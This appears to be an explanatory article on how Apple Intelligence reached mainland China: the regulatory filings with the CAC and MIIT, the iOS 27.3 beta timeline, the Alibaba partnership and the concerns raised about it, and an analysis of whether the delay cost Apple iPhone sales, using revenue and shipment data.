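In May 2025, the New York Times reported that White House officials and members of Congress were scrutinising the Alibaba deal. They feared it would help Alibaba improve its AI, spread censored chatbots and make Apple more dependent on Chinese rules about censorship and data. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, objected to Alibaba's alleged role in China's policy of using civilian technology for its military.

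That accusation returned in November 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba denied the allegations, which concerned the company in general and were not evidence that it would misuse requests from iPhones.

The ban on training in Apple's August guide would stop Alibaba from learning directly from users' requests, which partly addresses the fear of strengthening the company. But Alibaba still gains access to iPhone users, and if Reuters' sources are right, it also gained experience by helping Apple train a model. The concern about censorship is better founded, because Apple cannot offer the service without the filter. The filter does not affect people with foreign phones and accounts, but it still applies to mainland phones abroad.

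When criticized for its conduct in China, Apple usually answers that it must obey the law wherever it operates. It gave the same reason in the privacy text of the iOS 27 beta, which states that the mainland version follows domestic regulations, 快科技 reported. That explains the filter and the use of a filed Chinese model, but not why Apple has left users to guess where their requests go, since Chinese law does not prevent it from telling them.

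## How did Apple obtain approval, and what has it released since?

Apple needed clearance from two regulators. The CAC completed the generative AI filing for the iPhone on 8 July 2026, and in the autumn the MIIT added the AI models to the phones' network access permits. Apple gave developers a test version on 4 November. On 8 December it issued a release candidate of iOS 27.3, which becomes the final version if nobody finds a serious fault. It had not yet released the update to the public.

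| Date in 2026 | Step | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, published 15 July | The CAC completes the filing | Apple may offer the service on iPhones, once its other permits are in order |
| 29 September | The MIIT renews the iPhone Duo's permit | The phone may carry the filed AI models |
| 15 October | Cook announces a test version | Nothing new |
| 31 October | Apple announces the dates | Nothing new |
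| 4 November | First beta of iOS 27.3 | Developers can use the features on mainland iPhones |
| 8 December | Release candidate | Final testing |
| Later in December, planned | iOS 27.3 | All owners of compatible mainland iPhones can use the features |

### The filing in July

Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) submitted the filing, which covered Apple Intelligence on iPhones only, according to Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026). MacRumors reported that Alibaba described the companies' broader plan to Reuters the same week, in which Qwen would power features on iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple's headset.

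On 10 July the CAC published its regular update, with 120 services filed in May and June and a total of 988, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *"Apple智能"等7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务获备案*. Five days later it announced the phone makers' seven on-device services in a separate notice. The notice, from 网信中国, consists of one sentence and a list, and the sentence names only Apple Intelligence.

The filing number may indicate how long the review took. *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), a China Daily article, gives it as Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. The article does not explain the digits, but the first eight look like a date, 16 June 2025. The review was completed more than a year after that, so the date probably marks an earlier step, such as the acceptance of the application.

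This roughly fits the Financial Times report that the application was stuck at the CAC in June 2025. The report appeared on 4 June, before the date the digits may represent, but Apple may have submitted its documents some time before the application received its number. If the digits are a date, the review took almost 13 months from then.

### Why the filing did not lead to a launch

When the CAC published the filing, MacRumors noted that approval usually comes a few months before a release, which suggested an autumn launch. Apple released iOS 27 in mid-September, but the features remained unavailable in mainland China.

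One reason was that Apple still needed a second clearance. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, an article on ChinaTechNews.com, describes the July decision as "initial clearance" and explains that the MIIT had to update the network access permits to include the AI models before a consumer launch.

China Daily reported that MIIT records published on 14 October show a permit renewal for the iPhone Duo, Apple's first foldable phone, completed on 29 September. The renewal added the filing numbers of Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's two models to the phone's permit. China Daily calls all three "newly filed", but Qwen's number ends in 20230901, which suggests a filing from 2023.

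The South China Morning Post reported that the MIIT had also cleared Alibaba's two models for the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones, though the date of 29 September is known only for the iPhone Duo.

The software also seems to have been unfinished. In August, the fifth beta of iOS 27 contained text for a mainland version with a security component from a local company, but TechNode noted that the text did not establish a launch date. Gurman had said in March that the service had been ready for months. Apple may have had a working version in the spring and then had to adapt it to iOS 27 or to the regulator's requirements.

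Another technical reason, according to Wallstreetcn, is that some image recognition still relied on Google's reverse image search. This is weak evidence about the software in July, because Gurman had made the same point about the March appearance, and other parts of the Wallstreetcn article also seem to date from March.

Apple's release schedule probably added some weeks to the delay. By early October, developers already had the third beta of iOS 27.2, according to headlines on MacRumors. A permit dated 29 September came late for that version, so iOS 27.3 was the next convenient release. Apple has not confirmed this explanation.

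### From the announcement to the release candidate

On 14 October, Bloomberg reported the plan for a December release. The next day, Tim Cook, who had moved from chief executive to executive chairman, told an interviewer in Shanghai that China had approved Apple Intelligence and that a test version would follow later that month. Cook had already told investors about the approval in July, so only the test version was news. It arrived on 4 November, slightly later than he had said.

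Apple published the dates on its Chinese website at the end of October. The first release would not include Siri AI. Hüber pointed out in *Qwen-Chatbot* that Siri AI was also missing in the European Union. Its absence in China is therefore not enough to show that Chinese regulators had objected to it.

The beta of 4 November was the first version that Apple deliberately offered to people outside the company on mainland iPhones. The update took up 13 gigabytes, according to 上游新闻's *苹果推送iOS 27.3开发者测试版，国行苹果智能上线*, a reprint from the Shanghai news site The Paper. The Paper's reporter found that the features worked as they do abroad.

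Some users told The Paper that the Clean Up tool did not edit certain photos and displayed a message that its use was restricted. This may be an early sign of what the Chinese content filter blocks, but the article does not describe the photos or explain the restriction, and nobody appears to have tried the same photos on a foreign iPhone.

Apple released the third beta on 1 December, two weeks after the second, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). The release candidate followed a week later. In *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026), 快科技 expected the public version in the week beginning 14 December, based on Apple's usual practice and assuming that testers found no major problem. To use the features, owners will have to set both the phone and Siri to Simplified Chinese or English.

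The iPad and Mac are further behind. Reports on 9 November described a registration for both, but MacDailyNews wrote on 2 December that they were still waiting for separate regulatory approval. Both accounts can be true if the registration was only one step, as it was for the iPhone. 凤凰网科技 reported that Apple has promised support on other platforms once it has the necessary approvals, but has not given a date.

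### The support guide in August

Apple made a second slip between the filing and the permits. On 8 August, Reuters found that Apple's support site included the guide to connecting Qwen on a Mac, and Apple had removed it by the following day.

MacRumors compared this with the March appearance because Apple had again briefly published something for China and then withdrawn it. In March, people could turn on and use AI features, whereas in August they could only read instructions, and no Mac user is known to have made the connection work. The March appearance probably broke the Interim Measures, but publishing a help page is very unlikely to have done so, because it does not provide a generative AI service.

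The guide nevertheless gave a more accurate preview of the Chinese service than the March appearance did. The phones in March had probably been running the international version, while the guide described the connection to Alibaba that Apple was preparing for the mainland. The guide was also legally premature, because it was for Macs and the July filing covered only iPhones.

The technology analyst Liu Dingding told the Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, that Apple might have removed the guide because of technical adjustments connected with the regulatory process, and that the removal did not necessarily mean a change of plan. The later iPhone beta included the same kind of Qwen connection, which supports his second point. The reason for the removal is unconfirmed, and a publishing mistake would explain it equally well.

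MacRumors called the guide "the clearest signal yet" about the timing of the Mac version, but Apple still had not released that version four months later.

### Two reports of an earlier launch

On Apple's earnings call on 30 July, Cook said that Apple had recently received approval for the original features in China and was still working through their rollout, according to the Apple news site iClarified. He also said that Siri AI needed additional work. Some accounts of the call gave the impression that a first rollout in China had already begun.

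In July, Apple had permission from the CAC and was preparing a release. "Working through" the rollout did not mean that it had begun. In September, according to Apple's support page, Apple Intelligence still did not work on devices bought in mainland China. Cook's announcement of a forthcoming test version in October also makes sense only if the service had not yet launched.

The other report came from Wallstreetcn on 15 July. According to Wallstreetcn, Gurman said on the day of the CAC's notice that Apple had recently opened a beta to some mainland users for about an hour. If true, this would have been a second accidental release, just after the filing.

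The details suggest a date in March. Wallstreetcn wrote that the features required iOS 26.4 and that Apple had released the first beta of iOS 26.5 the same day. That beta came out on the night of the March appearance, whereas by mid-July Apple was testing iOS 27 with the public. The article also repeats Gurman's statements that the release was unrelated to the iOS 26.5 beta and that a feature depended on Google. In August, when MacRumors looked for a precedent for the support guide, it mentioned the March incident but none in July.

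Wallstreetcn's figure of one hour is shorter than the three hours CnTechPost reported, perhaps because it came from a post written while events were still unfolding. An early post could also explain why Wallstreetcn wrote that people who had activated the features could keep using them, whereas City News Service reported that they lost access.

If the article does describe March, the phones downloaded about 9.5 gigabytes of models that night. The Chinese beta in November needed up to 7 gigabytes. The difference could mean that the two were different versions, but Apple could also have made the download smaller between March and November.

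### Explanations for the long wait

The Chinese release is planned for almost 26 months after the first American release in October 2024. If the filing number does contain a date, the wait divides into three periods that no single explanation covers: about seven and a half months from the American release to that date, almost 13 months from that date to the filing, and a little over five months from the filing to the planned release.

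Techlicious noted in July that China's content rules prevented Apple from simply switching on its international version. Apple did not find a main partner until early 2025. That search and the preparation of a model for the security assessment can explain much of the first period.

But the rules did not reserve the market for Chinese companies' models, since the CAC accepted filings for Apple's and Samsung's services. It had already processed nearly a thousand others, so the content rules alone are a poor explanation for a review of more than a year. Apple's model may have failed some tests and needed changes, but neither Apple nor the CAC has reported this.

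The lack of a settled approval route for on-device models better explains the second period. The standard's requirements for these models took effect only in November 2025, and eight months later the CAC cleared Apple together with its Chinese competitors. Those competitors had also lacked approval, which makes a cause specific to Apple less likely.

One objection to this explanation is that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers had long offered AI features, as *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* points out, so the missing route had not kept them out of the market. But Apple, as a foreign company with a prominent application pending, had more reason than they did to wait for formal clearance.

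The third explanation is trade tension between China and the United States. The Financial Times had linked the delay to this tension in June 2025, but the political climate had improved by the time of the filing. In July 2026, Cook said that "the engagement between the countries is really good", according to Fox Business' *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge*. He also mentioned attending a state dinner in April, about three months before the filing.

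The timing suggests a possible link between the dinner and the approval, but Cook did not connect them, and he had a commercial interest in speaking well of both governments. The CAC had accepted a filing for Tesla's customer service bot, so it was not refusing all American applicants. But such a bot is much less prominent than an AI system built into the iPhone, and officials could have treated Apple's application differently. Trade tension may have slowed the review, but it does not explain why the Chinese phone makers received their filings on the same day as Apple.

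The third period is the easiest to explain, since the MIIT permits and the beta tests account for most of it.

### Whether March affected the timing

No public evidence links the March appearance to the date of the approval. The regulator already had Apple's application in June 2025, and reports of missed launch dates began well before March. The filing came 99 days after the appearance, but that interval is little evidence of an effect without knowing when the CAC would otherwise have decided.

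The joint notice makes it less likely that the CAC either delayed Apple's application to punish it for the accidental release or hurried it along after seeing that the features could reach the public by accident. The other six companies had nothing to do with Apple's mistake and completed their filings in the same group. The CAC could have punished Apple by leaving it out of that group. It also would not have needed to clear Huawei and Samsung if it only wanted to help Apple.

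The accidental release in March may still have had a smaller effect, if officials then asked Apple for stronger safeguards against another one and Apple spent some of the following months adding them. The CAC's notice gives no reasons for its decision, and Apple has not said what it was asked during the review.

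## Did the absence of Apple Intelligence cost Apple sales in China?

The delay may have reduced Apple's sales in China, but nobody has shown that it reduced them by much. A large effect was plausible in early 2025, when Apple's Chinese sales were falling. It became less plausible from the autumn of 2025, when Apple's revenue began to grow faster in China than in its other regions even though the features were still missing.

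### Who made the claim

Apple shipped 17 per cent fewer phones to shops and distributors in mainland China in 2024 than the year before, and dropped from first place to third, behind Vivo and Huawei. New Straits Times' *Apple loses smartphone sales crown in China, drops to third in 2024* (2025) took these figures from the research firm Canalys and named the lack of AI in the latest iPhones as one factor reducing Apple's competitiveness. IDC (2025), another research firm, blamed stronger competition and uncertainty about when Apple Intelligence would reach China. In The Star's *iPhone loses global market share with Apple AI absent in China* (2025), Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research said the iPhone 16 had a mixed response partly because the features were missing at launch.

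Tim Cook gave the claim some support on an earnings call in January 2025. According to the transcript published by Fortune (2025), he said that iPhone 16 sales had compared better with the previous year's in markets that had Apple Intelligence than in markets that did not. An analyst then asked about Greater China, where revenue had fallen by 11 per cent. Cook attributed over half of the fall to sellers reducing their stock, which lowers Apple's revenue even if customers buy as many phones as before. He went on to mention the missing features and the intense competition. By his estimate, these and any other causes together accounted for at most about five percentage points of the fall.

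Cook's comparison between markets is also weak evidence. Mainland China was one of the main places without Apple Intelligence, so poor sales there would have lowered that group's results even if they had other causes. Creative Strategies' *Apple’s Q1 FY25* pointed out that the markets where Apple had released the features usually do well in the quarter after a new iPhone release. Cook called the results "early indications", since a second batch of features had been available for only about two and a half weeks of the quarter.

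The decline also began before Apple Intelligence. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, noted in a separate Fortune article (2025) that Apple's Chinese revenue had fallen for six quarters in a row. The first of those quarters was in the summer of 2023, and Apple didn't announce the features until June 2024.

The claim nevertheless persisted. In September 2025, City News Service called Apple's lag in on-device AI a significant challenge as local rivals advanced quickly. That December, Lucas Zhong of the research firm Omdia said Chinese companies were moving faster and more openly on AI and putting more pressure on Apple (Benzinga, 2025). On the day of the March appearance, The Next Web wrote that the wait had hurt Apple's ability to compete, and noted that Huawei had narrowly overtaken Apple in 2025.

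Some analysts disagreed. Ming-Chi Kuo, who follows Apple's suppliers, had argued since mid-2024 that investors overestimated how many extra iPhones the features would sell, according to Apple World Today's *Analyst doubtful that Apple Intelligence will boost iPhone sales* (2025).

### Apple's results without the features

Apple's accounts show a strong recovery in Greater China. Revenue there rose 38 per cent to $25.53 billion in the quarter to December 2025, according to Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q*, a filing with the American securities regulator, gives $18.82 billion for the June 2026 quarter and $64.84 billion for the nine months to June. Subtracting the December and June quarters from the nine-month total leaves $20.50 billion for the March quarter, up 28 per cent. Revenue for the September quarter was $17.54 billion, up 21 per cent,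 according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026).

These quarters add up to about $82.4 billion for Apple's 2026 financial year, which ended in September, up from $64.4 billion the year before. The annual figures in OpenCapital's *China — Net Sales* start in 2021 and previously peaked at $74.2 billion in 2022; sales then fell for three years. Apple therefore had its best year of the period in China without offering Apple Intelligence on phones sold in the mainland.

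Apple's Greater China revenue is an imperfect measure of iPhone sales in mainland China because it includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Apple Intelligence was available, and covers Macs, services and other products. A stronger renminbi also made Chinese sales worth more in dollars. Still, Apple attributed the growth in the first nine months mainly to the iPhone, and research firms' estimates of mainland shipments support that.

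The shipment figures below for the last quarter of 2025 come from Counterpoint Research's *China Smartphone Shipments Slip 1.6% YoY in Q4 2025* (2026). Those for the following quarters come from IDC's *Huawei and Apple Support China Smartphone Market Resilience* (2026), *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China’s Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026) and *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). All changes are from the same quarter a year earlier.

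| Quarter | Apple's Greater China revenue | Change in revenue | iPhone shipments, mainland | All smartphone shipments, mainland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $25.53 billion | +38% | +28% | −1.6% |
| January–March 2026 | $20.50 billion | +28% | +33.3% | −3.3% |
| April–June 2026 | $18.82 billion | +22% | +24.4% | −4.3% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.54 billion | +21% | −4.3% | −15.4% |

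Apple ranked fifth in the mainland market in the second quarter of 2025, with a 13.9 per cent share. A year later it ranked second, with 18.1 per cent. Omdia's *Mainland China’s smartphone market shipments decline 2% in 2Q26* reports that Apple shipped 12.4 million iPhones that quarter, a record for a second quarter.

Apple did less well in the September quarter, when shipments fell slightly and revenue missed the $18.75 billion that analysts had expected. 凤凰网's *2026年Q3中国手机市场量跌价升* (2026), which reports IDC's later figures, attributes the fall in shipments to Apple having fewer models, though the new ones were received better than expected. Apple had also changed its launch schedule, so the quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026). Revenue probably rose despite the lower shipments because people bought more expensive phones. IDC found that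 the share of the whole market held by models costing over $600 rose by 7.1 percentage points.

Huawei's lead in 2025 is poor evidence that the missing features hurt Apple. Peng's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot* gives IDC's count as 46.7 million Huawei phones and 46.2 million iPhones. The gap was about 1 per cent, small enough for the ranking to depend on who was counting. Omdia's *Mainland China’s Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026) also put Huawei first but had Vivo narrowly ahead of Apple.

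Huawei owed its annual lead to the first half of the year, when price changes and government subsidies helped it, according to Counterpoint Research. Apple was the largest seller in the final quarter, which *China Smartphone Market Declined 0.8% in 4Q25* (Wong and Guo, 2026) attributes to the popularity of the iPhone 17 and discounts on its Pro models. The iPhone lacked Apple Intelligence in China all year, so the absence of Apple Intelligence cannot explain why sales recovered in the second half.

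### What Chinese rivals offered

Chinese phone makers had a head start in AI. Xiaomi and Vivo launched phones designed to run AI models in the last quarter of 2023, a year before Apple released its AI features in the United States, according to Canalys' *The appeal of AI smartphones to Chinese consumers (part one)*. Oppo built a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, into ColorOS, the software on its phones. Oppo also promised to bring generative AI to 100 million users worldwide, The Next Web reported. Huawei was developing its own chips, operating system and on-device models together, according to Counterpoint Research's *With China in Apple’s AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026).

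The label "AI phone" does not reliably show what people could do with a phone. Canalys counted 11.9 million AI-capable phones shipped in mainland China in the first quarter of 2024, including 5.7 million iPhones. Apple had not yet announced Apple Intelligence, so Canalys was counting phones with hardware that could run such features.

Rivals also made it easier to leave the iPhone. In 2025, the five largest Chinese brands promoted tools that moved data from an iPhone or let their own phones work alongside Apple devices. PYMNTS's *Apple’s AI Troubles Open Opportunities for China’s Smartphone Sector* summarises a Financial Times report that presented this as an attempt to gain customers while Apple struggled to introduce its AI. The report appeared on 7 December, during a quarter in which Apple's shipments rose by more than 25%. The tools may have won over some iPhone owners, but Apple made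 up for any losses by gaining other customers or selling more upgrades.

AI features do not appear to have decided which phone most people bought. Apple's shipments grew by 24.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 without them, more than those of four rivals that offered them. Huawei's shipments grew by 19.4 per cent, while Oppo's fell by 9.7 per cent, Vivo's by 11.4 per cent and Xiaomi's by 21.7 per cent.

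Prices fit this pattern much better. Memory chips had become more expensive, and most Android phone makers raised prices or reduced specifications. Huawei and Apple kept prices steady and offered promotions, according to IDC. Apple had also hinted at higher prices for its autumn models, which led some people to buy an iPhone 17 early. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated Apple's growth at 23 per cent and gave similar reasons for it.

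The following quarter better supports the claim about AI, because Huawei grew by 17.3 per cent while Apple's shipments fell by 4.3 per cent. But Apple's smaller range and late launch are enough to explain that fall, and Apple's share of the shrinking market still rose from 15.8 to 17.8 per cent.

### Why the figures cannot settle it

Apple might have sold even more phones in China with Apple Intelligence, so its growth there does not prove that it lost no sales. Apple shipped 9.6 million phones in the mainland in the second quarter of 2025, according to IDC figures in The Standard, and the 24.4 per cent rise took that to about 11.9 million a year later. If Apple Intelligence had increased the later figure by 5 per cent, to take an illustrative number, Apple would have shipped about 12.5 million phones and grown by 31 per cent. Nobody can observe what sales would have been with the missing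 features, and the published growth is as compatible with a loss of that size as with no loss.

Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of missing Apple Intelligence on sales. In January 2025, China introduced a national subsidy for phones below a certain price, and Apple cut the prices of some iPhone 16 models that spring so that buyers could claim it. The effect of the subsidies later faded. Then the iPhone 17 arrived, the price of memory rose and competitors' phones became more expensive.

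Apple may have lost few immediate sales in the quarter of the March appearance, even if many people wanted the features, because phones were in short supply. IDC wrote that Apple could have grown by more than 33.3 per cent in early 2026 if it had had enough supply. When a company is already selling nearly everything it can deliver, a feature that attracts more buyers mostly makes them wait longer.

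Comparing regions doesn't settle the question either. In the first nine months of Apple's 2026 financial year, revenue grew by 30 per cent in Greater China, 16 per cent in Europe and 11 per cent in the Americas. China had more room to recover after three years of decline. By the reasoning Cook used in January 2025, however, China's faster growth would mean that iPhones sell better without Apple Intelligence, which is absurd. A similar difference between markets could have produced the result he reported.

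### How much Chinese buyers care about AI

Surveys cover the features directly, but they record what people expect to do. Canalys's mid-2024 survey found that 43 per cent of Chinese respondents had a high or very high inclination towards AI phones, a larger share than in India or the United States. Only 1 per cent of Chinese respondents had no interest. About 71 per cent were willing to pay extra, though this could mean paying for app subscriptions or more data as well as for a more expensive phone.

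Far fewer people, 27 per cent, said that AI might make them change brands, which put it fourth among the reasons for switching, behind better specifications, value for money and vouchers. This is still a large minority and the best survey evidence that Apple could have lost customers. But considering a switch is much easier than making one, and the survey took place before anyone could use Apple Intelligence. Creative Strategies also observed that Chinese buyers have historically cared more about new hardware designs than about software.

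A more recent survey suggests only modest interest in Apple Intelligence. UBS, a bank, asked more than 7,500 smartphone users in China, the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan about their plans. According to MacTech (2026), 24 per cent would upgrade sooner for Apple Intelligence and the new Siri, a smaller share than before, and 31 per cent were indifferent. These results combine all five countries, so Chinese respondents may have answered differently.

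Counterpoint Research is more optimistic about demand in China and writes that Apple's customers there have been waiting anxiously for the features. It estimates that close to 95 million iPhones already in use there can run them. The owners of those phones will not have to buy anything to use Apple Intelligence once it is released, so any immediate increase in iPhone sales would have to come mainly from people with older iPhones or other brands.
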